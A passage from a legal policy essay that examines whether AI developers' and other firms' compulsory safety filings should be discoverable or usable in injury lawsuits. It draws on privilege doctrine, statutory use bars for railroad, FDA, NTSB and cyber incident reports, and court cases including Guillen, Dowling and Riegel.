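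A rule that only barred plaintiffs from using safety filings would still let the Raines use the Model Spec, probably their best document, because it is neither a frontier AI framework nor a transparency report. Much of the other evidence about rushed testing comes from former employees and press reports. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week and quotes an employee on the plans for the launch party. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), filed in July over a shooting, contains similar allegations about reduced testing.

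These are still allegations. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request in February to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including one by the Raines, who objected. The order paused all 12 until the court system assigned a trial judge to handle them together. The cases were still pending in May, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful-death suit in favour of the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

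Lawsuits against another chatbot company, Character.AI, got further. A judge let most of one family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The website AI Productivity reports that the company agreed in January 2026 to settle similar cases. A settlement sets no precedent, so it leaves open how much weight a jury would give a developer's safety documents.

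### Sharing a privileged report with a regulator

A safety filing is not normally privileged, because the company writes it for the regulator rather than to get legal advice, but the lawyers' investigation behind it may be privileged. After a serious incident, a company often hires an outside law firm to interview employees and report to the board, and the regulator may ask to see the findings. Cruise, for example, shared some privileged documents with the U.S. Department of Justice and received credit for cooperating.

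A company that shows a privileged document to the government may lose the privilege against everyone else. To keep it against private plaintiffs, the company has to argue for "selective waiver", meaning that it gave up the privilege only towards the government. Federal appeals courts have mostly rejected this argument.

In *Diversified Industries Inc v. H Meredith* (1978), the Eighth Circuit held that a company could give a privileged report to a regulator without waiving the privilege for other parties. Diversified, a metals company, had hired a law firm to investigate whether it kept a secret fund for bribing its customers' purchasing agents. It gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in response to a subpoena. Weatherhead, a customer, sued and demanded the report. Judge Heaney, writing for the court, held that Diversified had made only a limited waiver, since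 the SEC's investigation was separate and not public. He feared that companies might otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing. The ruling may have helped Diversified little in practice, since two dissenting judges noted that Weatherhead had by then obtained the information through the SEC.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the opposite conclusion in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, wanted prosecutors to investigate a former employee who had taken documents from his office and sent them to D.C. Comics. Prosecutors promised in a letter not to share the documents with outsiders unless a law or court order required it, and Toberoff gave them unredacted copies. D.C. Comics, which was suing Toberoff at the time, promptly asked for everything the prosecutors had received.

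In *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation*, Judge O'Scannlain (2012) ruled that Toberoff had waived any attorney-client privilege by giving documents to the government. He reasoned that the privilege exists to let clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and that protecting later disclosures to the government does not serve that purpose. The government's promise of confidentiality did not preserve the privilege. Neither did the subpoena, because Toberoff had asked for it and had not tried to withhold anything. By O'Scannlain's count, nine other federal appeals courts had already rejected selective waiver, which would let a party disclose privileged material to the government and still withhold it from others. Congress had also repeatedly declined to adopt it as a general rule.

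O'Scannlain also dismissed the Eighth Circuit's fear as unjustified, since companies had continued to hire outside lawyers and cooperate with the government. That is some evidence against a chilling effect, but it is an observation from judges, without figures, and it cannot show whether companies gave the government less than they would have under the Eighth Circuit's rule. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) explains the awkward choice facing a company that seeks leniency from prosecutors. The company can disclose its lawyers' work and risk private plaintiffs using it, or keep the privilege and cooperate less.

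A company does not automatically lose the privilege, however, if it objects to a demand and hands over the document only under compulsion. State privilege law usually governs injury claims brought under state law, and it may differ. The privilege never covers the underlying facts. Even in *Diversified*, the customer could still question employees and examine ordinary business records. The valve firm can therefore tell its regulator that 14 valves stuck without waiving the privilege over its lawyers' opinion on whether it will lose in court.

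### The European Union's new rules

European courts generally allow narrower discovery than American courts, but the EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 will give injured people more access to evidence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property or data. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A filing that shows what was wrong with the product therefore matters more than one that shows what the company knew.

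Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, the court presumes a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but would still face excessive difficulty in proving it despite the company's disclosures. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

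Under these rules, the valve firm could hurt its case more by withholding the March report than by producing it. The same would be true of a frontier developer and its test results. But a court can order a developer to disclose only evidence it has, so a developer that never ran the test has no results to withhold. The presumption for complex cases may still help the claimant, but the claimant would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

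## The case for keeping filings usable in court

If the worker's lawyer can show a jury the March report, the valve firm has to explain why it kept selling valves it knew were sticking. People who want filings to stay usable in court think it should have to. They argue that a law that makes a company write down a danger should not then withhold the document from someone injured by that danger.

### Who holds this view

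Few of the public comments NTIA collected for its 2024 report on AI accountability dealt with safe harbours. Two of those opposed protecting AI companies. Senator Dick Durbin warned against efforts to exempt those who develop, deploy or use AI from liability for the harm it causes, and Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights group, wrote that liability waivers "do not seem appropriate". Most of the comments in favour supported protecting outside researchers and auditors, although the AI Policy and Governance Working Group also wanted narrow protection for companies that take part in good-faith audits. NTIA took no side and called for thorough study of the options.

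By 2026 the opposition was larger and better organised. In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 29 other groups, including Public Citizen and the AI-safety organisations Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, urged the Senate not to override state AI laws broadly. They compared the idea to Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and argued that this law had let platforms escape responsibility for foreseeable harm. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) draw the same lesson from Section 230 in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*. Branch (2025) had already objected to broad immunity for AI developers when testifying to the House for Public Citizen. Common Cause (2026) criticised a California initiative on children's safety for limiting developers' liability, and an immunity bill in Illinois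 has met similar opposition. Others want to make lawsuits easier. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked Congress to pass bills on liability for dangerous chatbots, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a House Democrat's draft bill to help injured people sue AI developers.

Nearly all of these objections are to immunity or to federal law displacing state law. A use bar keeps the filing out of court but leaves the company liable, so a group could sign the February letter and still support a use bar. Most of the arguments against use bars come from judges and trial lawyers.

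### The injured person's evidence

The American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents trial lawyers, argued for keeping railroads' safety information usable in court. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Risk Reduction Program* (2020) requires the largest freight railroads, and others with poor safety records, to search systematically for hazards. It also stops people who sue for damages from obtaining or using information that a railroad compiled solely for that search. AAJ objected that many cases depend on proof that a railroad knew, or should have known, about a hazard. It added that the rule was one-sided, since the railroad could still demand evidence of what the injured person had known. When the agency issued a similar rule for passenger railroads, AAJ's *New Rule Will Allow Passenger Railroads to Hide Evidence of Safety Flaws* (2019) described lawsuits as the way victims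 had always exposed safety flaws.

The imbalance is worst when the person who knew what happened is dead. In *Gillman v. United States*, a widow pointed out that her husband had died almost immediately after the incident and that the defendant held all the evidence. She wanted the statements witnesses had given at the time because their memories would fade. The judge thought both she and the defendant were right. People harmed by AI may know even less than she did, since they may not realise an AI system was involved.

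The Federal Railroad Administration replied that its rule leaves injured people no worse off than if the hazard programme had never existed. They can still obtain anything they could have obtained before, and the rule does not protect information that another law requires a railroad to collect. Without the programme, the hazard analysis would not exist. This is a good answer when the law is the only reason a document exists, but it is weaker for frontier AI, because developers were publishing frameworks and system cards before any state required them. Barring the use of those documents in court would take away evidence that plaintiffs would have had anyway.

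The answer is also less reassuring in practice. Congress passed a similar rule for road-safety surveys, and Plaintiff Magazine's *Fighting Section 409 in dangerous condition of public property cases* warns lawyers that they will struggle to prove their case if a court excludes the data.

### The privilege of self-critical analysis

American courts have argued since 1970 about whether companies may keep their own safety reviews out of lawsuits. After Frank Bredice died in December 1966, Anne Bredice, the administrator of his estate, sued Doctors Hospital for malpractice and asked for the minutes of meetings at which the hospital's doctors had reviewed his death. The hospital held such meetings because its accrediting body required them at least monthly.

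In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), Judge Corcoran of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., refused to order disclosure of the minutes of meetings where doctors reviewed their colleagues' work. He reasoned that doctors would not criticise a colleague if a patient's lawyer could later quote them, and that opening the minutes to discovery would end the meetings. He allowed an exception only for extraordinary circumstances. The privilege of self-critical analysis began with his ruling, and other trial courts extended it to businesses. According to Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, one court protected the accident analysis and recommendations of a committee at Amtrak, the national passenger railroad.

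The U.S. Supreme Court considered a related claim after the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, in 1985. Tung complained of race and sex discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission demanded her file and those of five men who had fared better. The university wanted to withhold colleagues' confidential assessments unless the agency showed a specific need for them.

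The justices unanimously rejected this argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). They observed that any "smoking gun" proving discrimination was probably in those files. They worried that employers would use a privilege to obstruct investigations, and that law firms, publishers and others would soon claim one too. They also called the harm to candour speculative, because some reviewers might write more guardedly but others might support their opinions with specific examples to deflect a charge of bias. Above all, the justices thought that weighing candour against the need for evidence was mainly a job for legislatures, and Congress had created no such privilege. The case concerned a government agency's demand for personnel files, so it did not settle what an injured person may obtain from a company's safety files.

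The Ninth Circuit considered safety files two years later. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, hurt his back in 1988 when he slipped on deck. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company released heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings in 1987, said nothing else was relevant, and claimed the privilege for the rest. A magistrate ruled for the company, and the captain and chief mate then relied on that ruling to avoid saying who had known about the leak. The jury found for the company.

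In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the court ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. It reasoned that such records can show whether a company considered a hazard dangerous, whether it assigned someone to repair it, and what that person did. A privilege for manufacturers' safety reviews would also make it nearly impossible for plaintiffs to prove malice where punitive damages require it.

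The ruling covers only voluntary, routine reviews before an accident. The judges accepted that fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle investigations after an accident. They also conceded that it may be unfair to make a company give an opponent in court damaging assessments that the government forced it to write, and a company that makes a safety filing is in that position. Other courts have gone further in rejecting protection. For example, a federal magistrate judge held in *Spencer Savings Bank, SLA v. Excell Mortgage Corp* (1997) that federal common law contains no privilege for self-critical analysis.

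### Whether firms would investigate anyway

The Ninth Circuit was confident that companies would "rarely, if ever" cut back safety reviews because of discovery. It reasoned that companies want to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, and that a reputation for danger drives away workers and customers. The maritime lawyer Jeffrey Moller (2015) supports part of this reasoning, writing that no capable attorney would advise a client not to investigate accidents and near misses.

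The judges' main example is weaker than they realised. They noted that manufacturers still ran safety reviews even though an infamous Ford memorandum had exposed the company to enormous punitive damages in the Grimshaw case. They probably meant Ford's cost-benefit analysis, which the jury never saw. The example may still have some force, since other car makers probably also believed that the memorandum had led to the damages.

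Judge Corcoran had predicted the opposite in 1970, and neither court cited any measurement of how companies behave. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also applies better to a cruise line than to a frontier developer. Crew members notice oil on a deck, but customers cannot easily tell whether a developer has tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, so thorough testing does less for the developer's reputation.

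### Whether liability makes firms act on what they find

AAJ told the Federal Railroad Administration that the threat of disclosure pushes railroads to correct hazards immediately. An invented example with the valve firm shows how this could work. Suppose the firm can expect one burst unless it recalls the valves, a recall costs $7 million, and the worker's damages would be $10 million. The worker has a 90% chance of winning with the March report, a 50% chance without it, using test records and emails, and a 30% chance if the firm never tests its valves and so has no such records.

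| What the firm does | Expected cost if the report is usable | Expected cost under a use bar |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, finds the fault and recalls the valves | $7 million | $7 million |
| Tests, finds the fault and keeps selling | $9 million | $5 million |
| Never tests | $3 million | $3 million |

Once the firm has found the fault, a recall is its cheapest choice only if the report can be used in court. If the report is barred from court, the firm saves $2 million by filing it and carrying on without a recall. This is a strong argument that usable reports deter firms from leaving known faults in place. But the cheapest course under either rule is never to test, and usable reports make testing less attractive.

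Defenders of usable filings can answer that a company is liable for what it should have known as well as what it knew. If juries treated the failure to test as careless in itself, and the worker's chance of winning against an untested valve rose to 80%, never testing would cost the firm $8 million. Its cheapest choice would then be to test and recall if the report could be used in court, and to test and keep selling if it could not. The deterrence argument therefore depends on whether courts can tell when a company should have looked harder.

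The U.S. Supreme Court gave the argument some support in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about a drug warning. The plaintiff, Diana Levine, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The majority thought that state lawsuits can uncover unknown drug hazards and encourage manufacturers to disclose risks. Justice Breyer agreed in a separate opinion that this sometimes happens, but cautioned that lawsuits may at other times interfere with the specific warnings the FDA wants on a label.

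Liability can also lead companies to focus on managing lawsuits instead of risks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that when insurers began covering cyberattacks, they brought in lawyers early after an incident to shield information from discovery, and the lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect something similar if AI companies face greater liability. They add that insurers may avoid writing large policies for catastrophic risks, and that some companies may then ignore those risks. Damages are least effective at deterring the largest possible harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

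Regulatory fines may not make up for weaker liability. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. A jury's award is therefore the more serious threat to a large developer.

### Whether good records protect careful firms

A company that investigates thoroughly and fixes what it finds may want a jury to see its files. The law firm DLA Piper argued to NTIA that accountability measures reduce a company's liability after an accident by showing that it was diligent. Kierans and colleagues cite aircraft software, where regulators require developers to document their work throughout a program's life. They think the requirement has helped innovation because it makes companies less uncertain about their liability.

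If they are right, a use bar could hurt the companies that most deserve protection. The railroad rule keeps a hazard analysis out of evidence in damages suits, so even a careful railroad could not show its analysis to a jury. A bar that applied only to plaintiffs would avoid this, but it would let companies show the court only the pages that helped them, as Dowling's employer did.

The benefit to careful companies is easy to overstate. A thorough developer will find more risks than a careless one, and it will judge some of them acceptable. If one of those risks later kills someone, the plaintiff can use the filing to show that the developer considered the danger and went ahead. A careful company also can't count on cheaper insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers couldn't measure how secure their customers were, so they set most premiums by revenue or industry.

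### Whether a legal duty is enough

If the law already compels a company to file, it seems unnecessary to reward the company for filing. A federal court in New York took this view in 2003 when it refused to let a psychiatric provider withhold its quality reviews, according to Horty Springer's *Tortorici v. Goord*, a law firm's summary of the case. The court reasoned that because state law required the reviews, disclosure could not discourage the provider from doing them. Together with *Dowling*, this leaves companies little room to protect either voluntary reviews, which they would do anyway, or compulsory ones, which they have to do.

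A duty to file a report does not ensure that a company will look for problems or report them candidly. Congress encountered this with its own road-safety programme, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). States that wanted federal money for dangerous roads had to survey all their public roads for hazards. They feared that a diligent survey would expose them to lawsuits over accidents that happened before they could make repairs. In 1983 the Department of Transportation concluded that states' reluctance to be forthcoming and thorough was undermining the programme. Congress barred the surveys from evidence in 1987 and from discovery in 1991. The Justice Department's brief in the case also traced the law to a concern about thoroughness and candour.

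This is better evidence than a judge's intuition, but it has limits. The states had an obvious interest in complaining about liability, and they were applying for money rather than obeying an unconditional order. Closer federal checks on the surveys might have worked as well.

Railroad workers' lawyers proposed such a check, telling the Federal Railroad Administration that unions would keep railroads honest by helping to identify hazards. The agency agreed that employees' participation was essential, but doubted that it alone could overcome a railroad's reluctance. AAJ also pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration had required airlines to run safety-management systems without limiting discovery. The railroad agency answered that Congress had given it wider powers to protect information. Those powers explain why it could adopt the protection, but not why railroads needed it when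 airlines did not.

A regulator can partly close the gap by specifying what a company must test. It can tell the valve firm to test 200 valves at a given pressure and report how many stick, and an inspector can repeat the test. But for a new AI model, the developer may be the only one who knows which dangerous abilities to look for or how to bring them out. An outside evaluator with enough access to the model could make some of the same checks. Without one, a regulator or jury may be unable to judge whether a developer that found nothing had searched thoroughly.

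## The case for protecting the report but not the conduct

The valve firm's regulator could use the March report to prevent the September accident, but the worker's lawyer could use it only afterwards. People who favour a use bar put the regulator's need first, so they want the firm to write frankly in March without worrying that a jury will later read the report. They would still make the firm pay for the injury if the worker can prove the case with other evidence.

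Early reports can also mislead a jury. In its guidance *Medical Device Reporting*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI says that plaintiffs seek reports about medical devices to prove that a device caused an injury or that someone knew of a problem, but warns that these reports are often incomplete, speculative and wrong. Those flaws are a good reason to distrust a report as proof of what caused an injury, but a poor reason to exclude it as proof of knowledge, because a firm that reported a suspicion had that suspicion, whether or not it was right. The case for a full use bar therefore rests mainly on encouraging candour.

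In the valve firm example, with its invented figures, a use bar makes testing less costly but still not the cheapest choice, and a firm that has found the fault saves money by continuing to sell the valves. The public gains from the bar only if the regulator acts on the candid report, for instance by ordering a recall. But a firm that expects such an order has another reason not to look for faults, which the bar does not remove.

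### What existing statutes keep out of court

Congress has protected railroad accident reports since 1910. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, nobody suing for damages over a railroad accident may use any part of the railroad's report on it or the government's. The railroad is giving a compulsory account of its own accident, much as a frontier developer does when it reports a safety incident.

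Makers of food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics get much less protection. Under section 379v of title 21 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1997, a safety report to the FDA is not necessarily an admission that the product malfunctioned or hurt anyone, and the company may deny that the report is one. The Code of Federal Regulations has a similar disclaimer for device reports, which also covers the company's employees. But these disclaimers don't stop a court from admitting a report as evidence, and MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*, an article for device makers, discusses why some courts have done so.

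Protecting the report but not the conduct makes most sense where a company has to pass on other people's complaints. The maker of a nonprescription drug must send the FDA, within 15 business days, any report it receives of a serious adverse event associated with the drug, whether or not it thinks the drug caused the event. The maker can attach a denial, which stays with the report if the FDA releases it. A plaintiff can then use the report to show that the company had heard of the problem, but the jury should not treat it as an admission that the drug was the cause. A denial would help a frontier developer less if its own tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon, since the developer would be reporting its own conclusion.

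Hospitals get stronger protection than device makers, even when both report the same injury. A hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. For serious injuries, it normally tells only the manufacturer. Under section 360i of title 21 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use the hospital's report in a civil case involving private parties, unless the person who made it knew the information was false. The manufacturer may then have to file its own report, which gets only the disclaimer. The reports Jan Hughes used against Boston Scientific were manufacturer reports.

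A frontier developer resembles a device maker because it reports on its own product. Advocates of a use bar for AI therefore have to explain why developers deserve more protection than device makers, though they can cite the railroad rule as a precedent.

Some rules protect an official investigator's conclusions instead of a company's filing. A rule in the U.S. Code that goes back to 1958 covers the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Nobody may use any part of the Board's report on an accident in a suit for damages arising from that accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the barred report as the one containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and defines the investigator's factual report separately. A judge can admit cockpit recordings that the Board has not published, but only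 under seal.

Lawyers can't easily get around the bar by having an expert repeat the Board's conclusions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington State struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can send reviews of medical errors to outside organisations that study them. The Act generally protects these reviews, called "patient safety work product", from both discovery and use in evidence. It does not protect the patient's medical record or information that the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system.

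| Document | What the rule bars | What an injured person can still use | What forfeits the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety report to the FDA | Nothing, but the report is not necessarily an admission | All other evidence, and the report itself if the judge admits it | No forfeiture clause |
| Hospital's device report | Any use in a civil case involving private parties | Medical records, testimony, and the manufacturer's own report if the judge admits it | The reporter knew that the information was false |
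| Railroad's accident report | Any use in a damages suit over the accident | Witnesses, physical evidence and other records | No forfeiture clause |
| Accident board's report | Any use in a damages suit over the accident | The investigator's factual report, witnesses, and recordings under seal | No forfeiture clause |
| Patient safety work product | Discovery and use in evidence | Medical records and information kept separately | In a criminal case, a judge can order disclosure of material evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere |
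| Cyber incident report | Discovery and any use before a court or regulator, including of records made solely to prepare the report | Records made for any other purpose | No exception for false reports |

### The rule for cyber incident reports

Congress wrote the most elaborate of these protections in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The Act will require many companies in 16 critical sectors, such as energy and finance, to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe one has happened. They will also have to report ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. A company may therefore have to report an intrusion before it knows how the intruder got in.

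Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, nobody can obtain the report in discovery or use it in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same protection covers drafts, emails and other records the company created "for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". Other records remain as open to discovery as before. If an engineer logged the intrusion to repair the network, customers who sue can demand the log even if the company copied it into the report.

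The Act thus combines a use bar, a privilege, and a confidentiality rule that exempts the reports from public-records laws. A company that files a report does not waive any privilege, whereas Marc Toberoff, the film producer, lost his by giving documents to prosecutors. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report that complies with the rules, but customers can still sue over the weak security that let the intruder in.

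Congress also generally barred federal, state and local governments from regulating or punishing a company using information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. A government body is exempt if it has expressly let companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. This limit addresses companies' fear of regulators, which an ordinary use bar leaves in place, but it also defeats much of the purpose of a candid report. It may be sensible for cyberattacks, since the reporting company is usually a victim and CISA can use the report to warn other likely targets. It would work badly for an AI regulator that needed to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

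The bar applies to any trial and, oddly, has no exception for a report the company knew was false. Read literally, it could keep a false report out of evidence when the company is prosecuted for filing it. Prosecutors might persuade a court to reject that reading, but Congress avoided the problem for hospital reports by limiting the bar on those reports to private civil cases and making an exception for information known to be false.

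Courts have not had to decide how these protections apply to compulsory reports, because companies are not yet required to file them. CISA proposed its implementing rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

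### Where the Supreme Court drew the line in *Guillen*

A use bar has to separate the protected document from the facts in it. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Pierce County v. Guillen*, which concerned the road-hazard surveys that states feared would attract lawsuits. Congress had originally protected data "compiled" for the federal road-safety programme. In 1995, after some courts had protected only material that an agency had generated itself, Congress extended the protection to data "collected" for the programme.

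Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington, on 5 July 1996. The county had applied unsuccessfully for federal money to improve the intersection. It applied again in April, and won approval three weeks after she died. Her family's lawyer asked for the intersection's accident history, but explicitly excluded reports written specifically for a road-improvement project. The county refused to provide anything.

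The parties disagreed about records such as a sheriff's report on an earlier crash, if the county's public works department had later obtained a copy for its funding application. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes three readings of the law:

- The county argued that the report was now protected everywhere, including in the sheriff's own files.
- The family argued that it was protected nowhere, because the public works department had not created it.
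- The federal government argued that it was protected in the public works department's files but not in the sheriff's.

Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, agreed with the government. He reasoned that the county's reading was too broad, because privileges impede the search for truth and courts should read them narrowly. The family's reading was the narrowest, but it would have made the 1995 amendment pointless.

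Thomas found no sign that Congress wanted to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the programme had never existed, but Congress also did not want the programme to become an "effort-free tool" for suing governments. Without protection, a county that surveyed its roads diligently would have gathered much of the evidence plaintiffs needed to sue it in one place.

Thomas concluded that Congress could reasonably believe that protection would lead to more diligent surveys and franker discussion of dangerous roads. The Court therefore upheld the law. It was deciding only whether Congress had the constitutional power to pass it, so it did not need to find that the protection had worked.

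A use bar sensibly aims to leave plaintiffs no worse off, but the Court's method suits a county better than a company. Pierce County's sheriff's office kept accident reports for its own reasons. The valve firm has one group of engineers, who may test a valve both to improve it and to complete the regulator's form. A frontier developer may hold the only copy of its test results, unless an outside evaluator has also tested the model. The cyber Act's test works better for a single company because it depends on why someone created a record, not on which office holds it.

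### An early proposal for frontier AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which developers would report risk assessments, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. These reports would go to governments, other participating developers and independent experts, but only governments would receive details of how developers trained their models.

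Kolt and colleagues recognised that reporting could expose developers to more liability, and that a duty to disclose test results might deter some from testing rigorously. They proposed that, if governments made reporting part of a regulatory system, developers should have a safe harbour from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework", perhaps modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. They suggested combining this with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and with approved auditors who could help to detect it.

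The brief proposal does not say whether liability arising from participation means only a lawsuit over the filing itself or also includes the use of the filing in a lawsuit over an injury. The phrase does not naturally cover liability for the injury itself, which results from the model and not from the report, so the proposal seems closer to a use bar than to immunity. Three of the ten authors, including Kolt, worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer that would benefit from such protection. The others were at universities and research institutes.

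Kolt and colleagues also proposed that only developers who contribute reports should receive safety information from other developers. This would give companies a reason to report without depriving injured people of evidence, though it would do little to motivate a developer that thinks it has nothing to learn from its rivals.

Similar ideas have since appeared in legislation. SB 53 only keeps AI incident reports confidential. The federal draft that DLA Piper describes is closer to what Kolt and colleagues suggested, because it includes liability protections for sharing information.

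### Whether firms would hide damaging facts in protected reports

The main objection to a use bar is that firms will put their most damaging facts in the protected report to keep them from a jury. Pierce County's argument shows that this worry is realistic. Under the county's reading of the law, it could have shielded a sheriff's accident report just by sending a copy to the public works department for a funding application. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, but only in January 2003, almost six and a half years after the family's lawyer first asked for the records, which is longer than many injured people could wait.

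The cyber Act's wording would make it harder for a firm to use a report to shield other evidence. If the valve firm reported that 14 valves had stuck, it would still have to hand over the original test log, and its engineers would have to answer questions under oath about what they saw. Labelling an email "prepared for the regulator" would not be enough to protect it, since a party that claims a privilege normally has to prove that it applies. If managers also used the email to decide whether to keep selling the valves, the firm could not show that the email's sole purpose was the report.

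A more careful firm might avoid creating the other records. Its engineers could discuss the results by phone and write them down only in the draft for the regulator. A rule that leaves other records open to discovery wouldn't help the worker then. Schwarcz and Wolff describe lawyers discouraging record-keeping after cyberattacks, which suggests that some firms would try this.

Legislators can respond by separately requiring firms to keep the underlying records. Makers of nonprescription drugs, for example, must keep their records about each adverse event for six years and let FDA inspectors see them. If the valve firm had to keep its raw test results too, and the use bar did not cover them, the worker could not use the firm's summary of the fault but could still use the evidence behind it.

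Compulsory testing makes the boundary harder to draw. Suppose a law requires a developer to test whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon and to report the result. The developer could argue that it created the test results solely to prepare the report. If a court agreed, the bar would cover the best evidence of what the developer knew. This might be fair if the developer would never have run the test otherwise. But a developer that also uses the results to choose safeguards or decide on a release would struggle to show that reporting was their sole purpose. A legislature could rule out this argument by stating that raw test results are never protected.

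Firms could also abuse the protection by filing reports that are accurate but incomplete, as Cruise did when it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Such a report might not fall under the exception for hospital reports, which requires false information. A broader exception could remove protection from anyone who knowingly omits an important fact. The injured person would have trouble proving the omission without seeing the report, so a judge might have to compare the report privately with the firm's other records.

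These limits help only people who already suspect that the firm was at fault. Once the worker sues, a competent lawyer will routinely ask for every test of that valve model. But if the report is both secret and barred from evidence, as under the cyber Act, the worker may never learn of a reason to sue. Legislators could instead make the report public and bar only its use at trial, so a lawyer could read it and look for other proof. Some firms would still write less than they knew, because a published report can prompt a lawsuit even if no jury sees it.

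## The case for immunity in exchange for filing

A use bar would keep one document out of the worker's case, but the valve firm could still lose. Supporters of immunity would go further and free the firm from liability for some or all of the injuries its valves caused, if it disclosed its risks or passed an outside inspection. American law already treats some products this way once a regulator has approved them.

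### Approved devices and drugs

In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery after a heart attack. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as Riegel's, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, the balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that the Riegels could not sue over a claim that the catheter's design or label was unsafe, because the FDA had approved both. Federal law forbids states to impose extra requirements on devices, and the Court counted a jury's verdict as such a requirement. The majority reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' lawsuits without giving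 them another way to get compensation. Patients can still sue a company that broke a federal rule, which is why Hughes and Stengel relied on missing reports.

The protection depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court denied it to the maker of a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared because the part resembled a device already on the market. The agency spent about 20 hours on an average clearance of this kind, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval.

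Michigan went further for drugs. Under a 1995 law, a manufacturer was not liable for injuries from an FDA-approved drug if the drug and its label complied with the approval. The manufacturer lost this defence if it had bribed an official, or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have kept the drug off the market. But in 2004 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the *Buckman* ruling on fraud against the FDA and held that patients could use the fraud exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in a case about the diabetes drug Rezulin, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings standing. Michigan repealed the defence in 2023.

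### A federal bill for AI used by professionals

The AI proposals mostly replace the regulator's approval with a requirement that is easier to meet. Under the RISE Act, the 2025 bill on AI used by licensed professionals, the developer has to publish documents, but no agency has to read them first.

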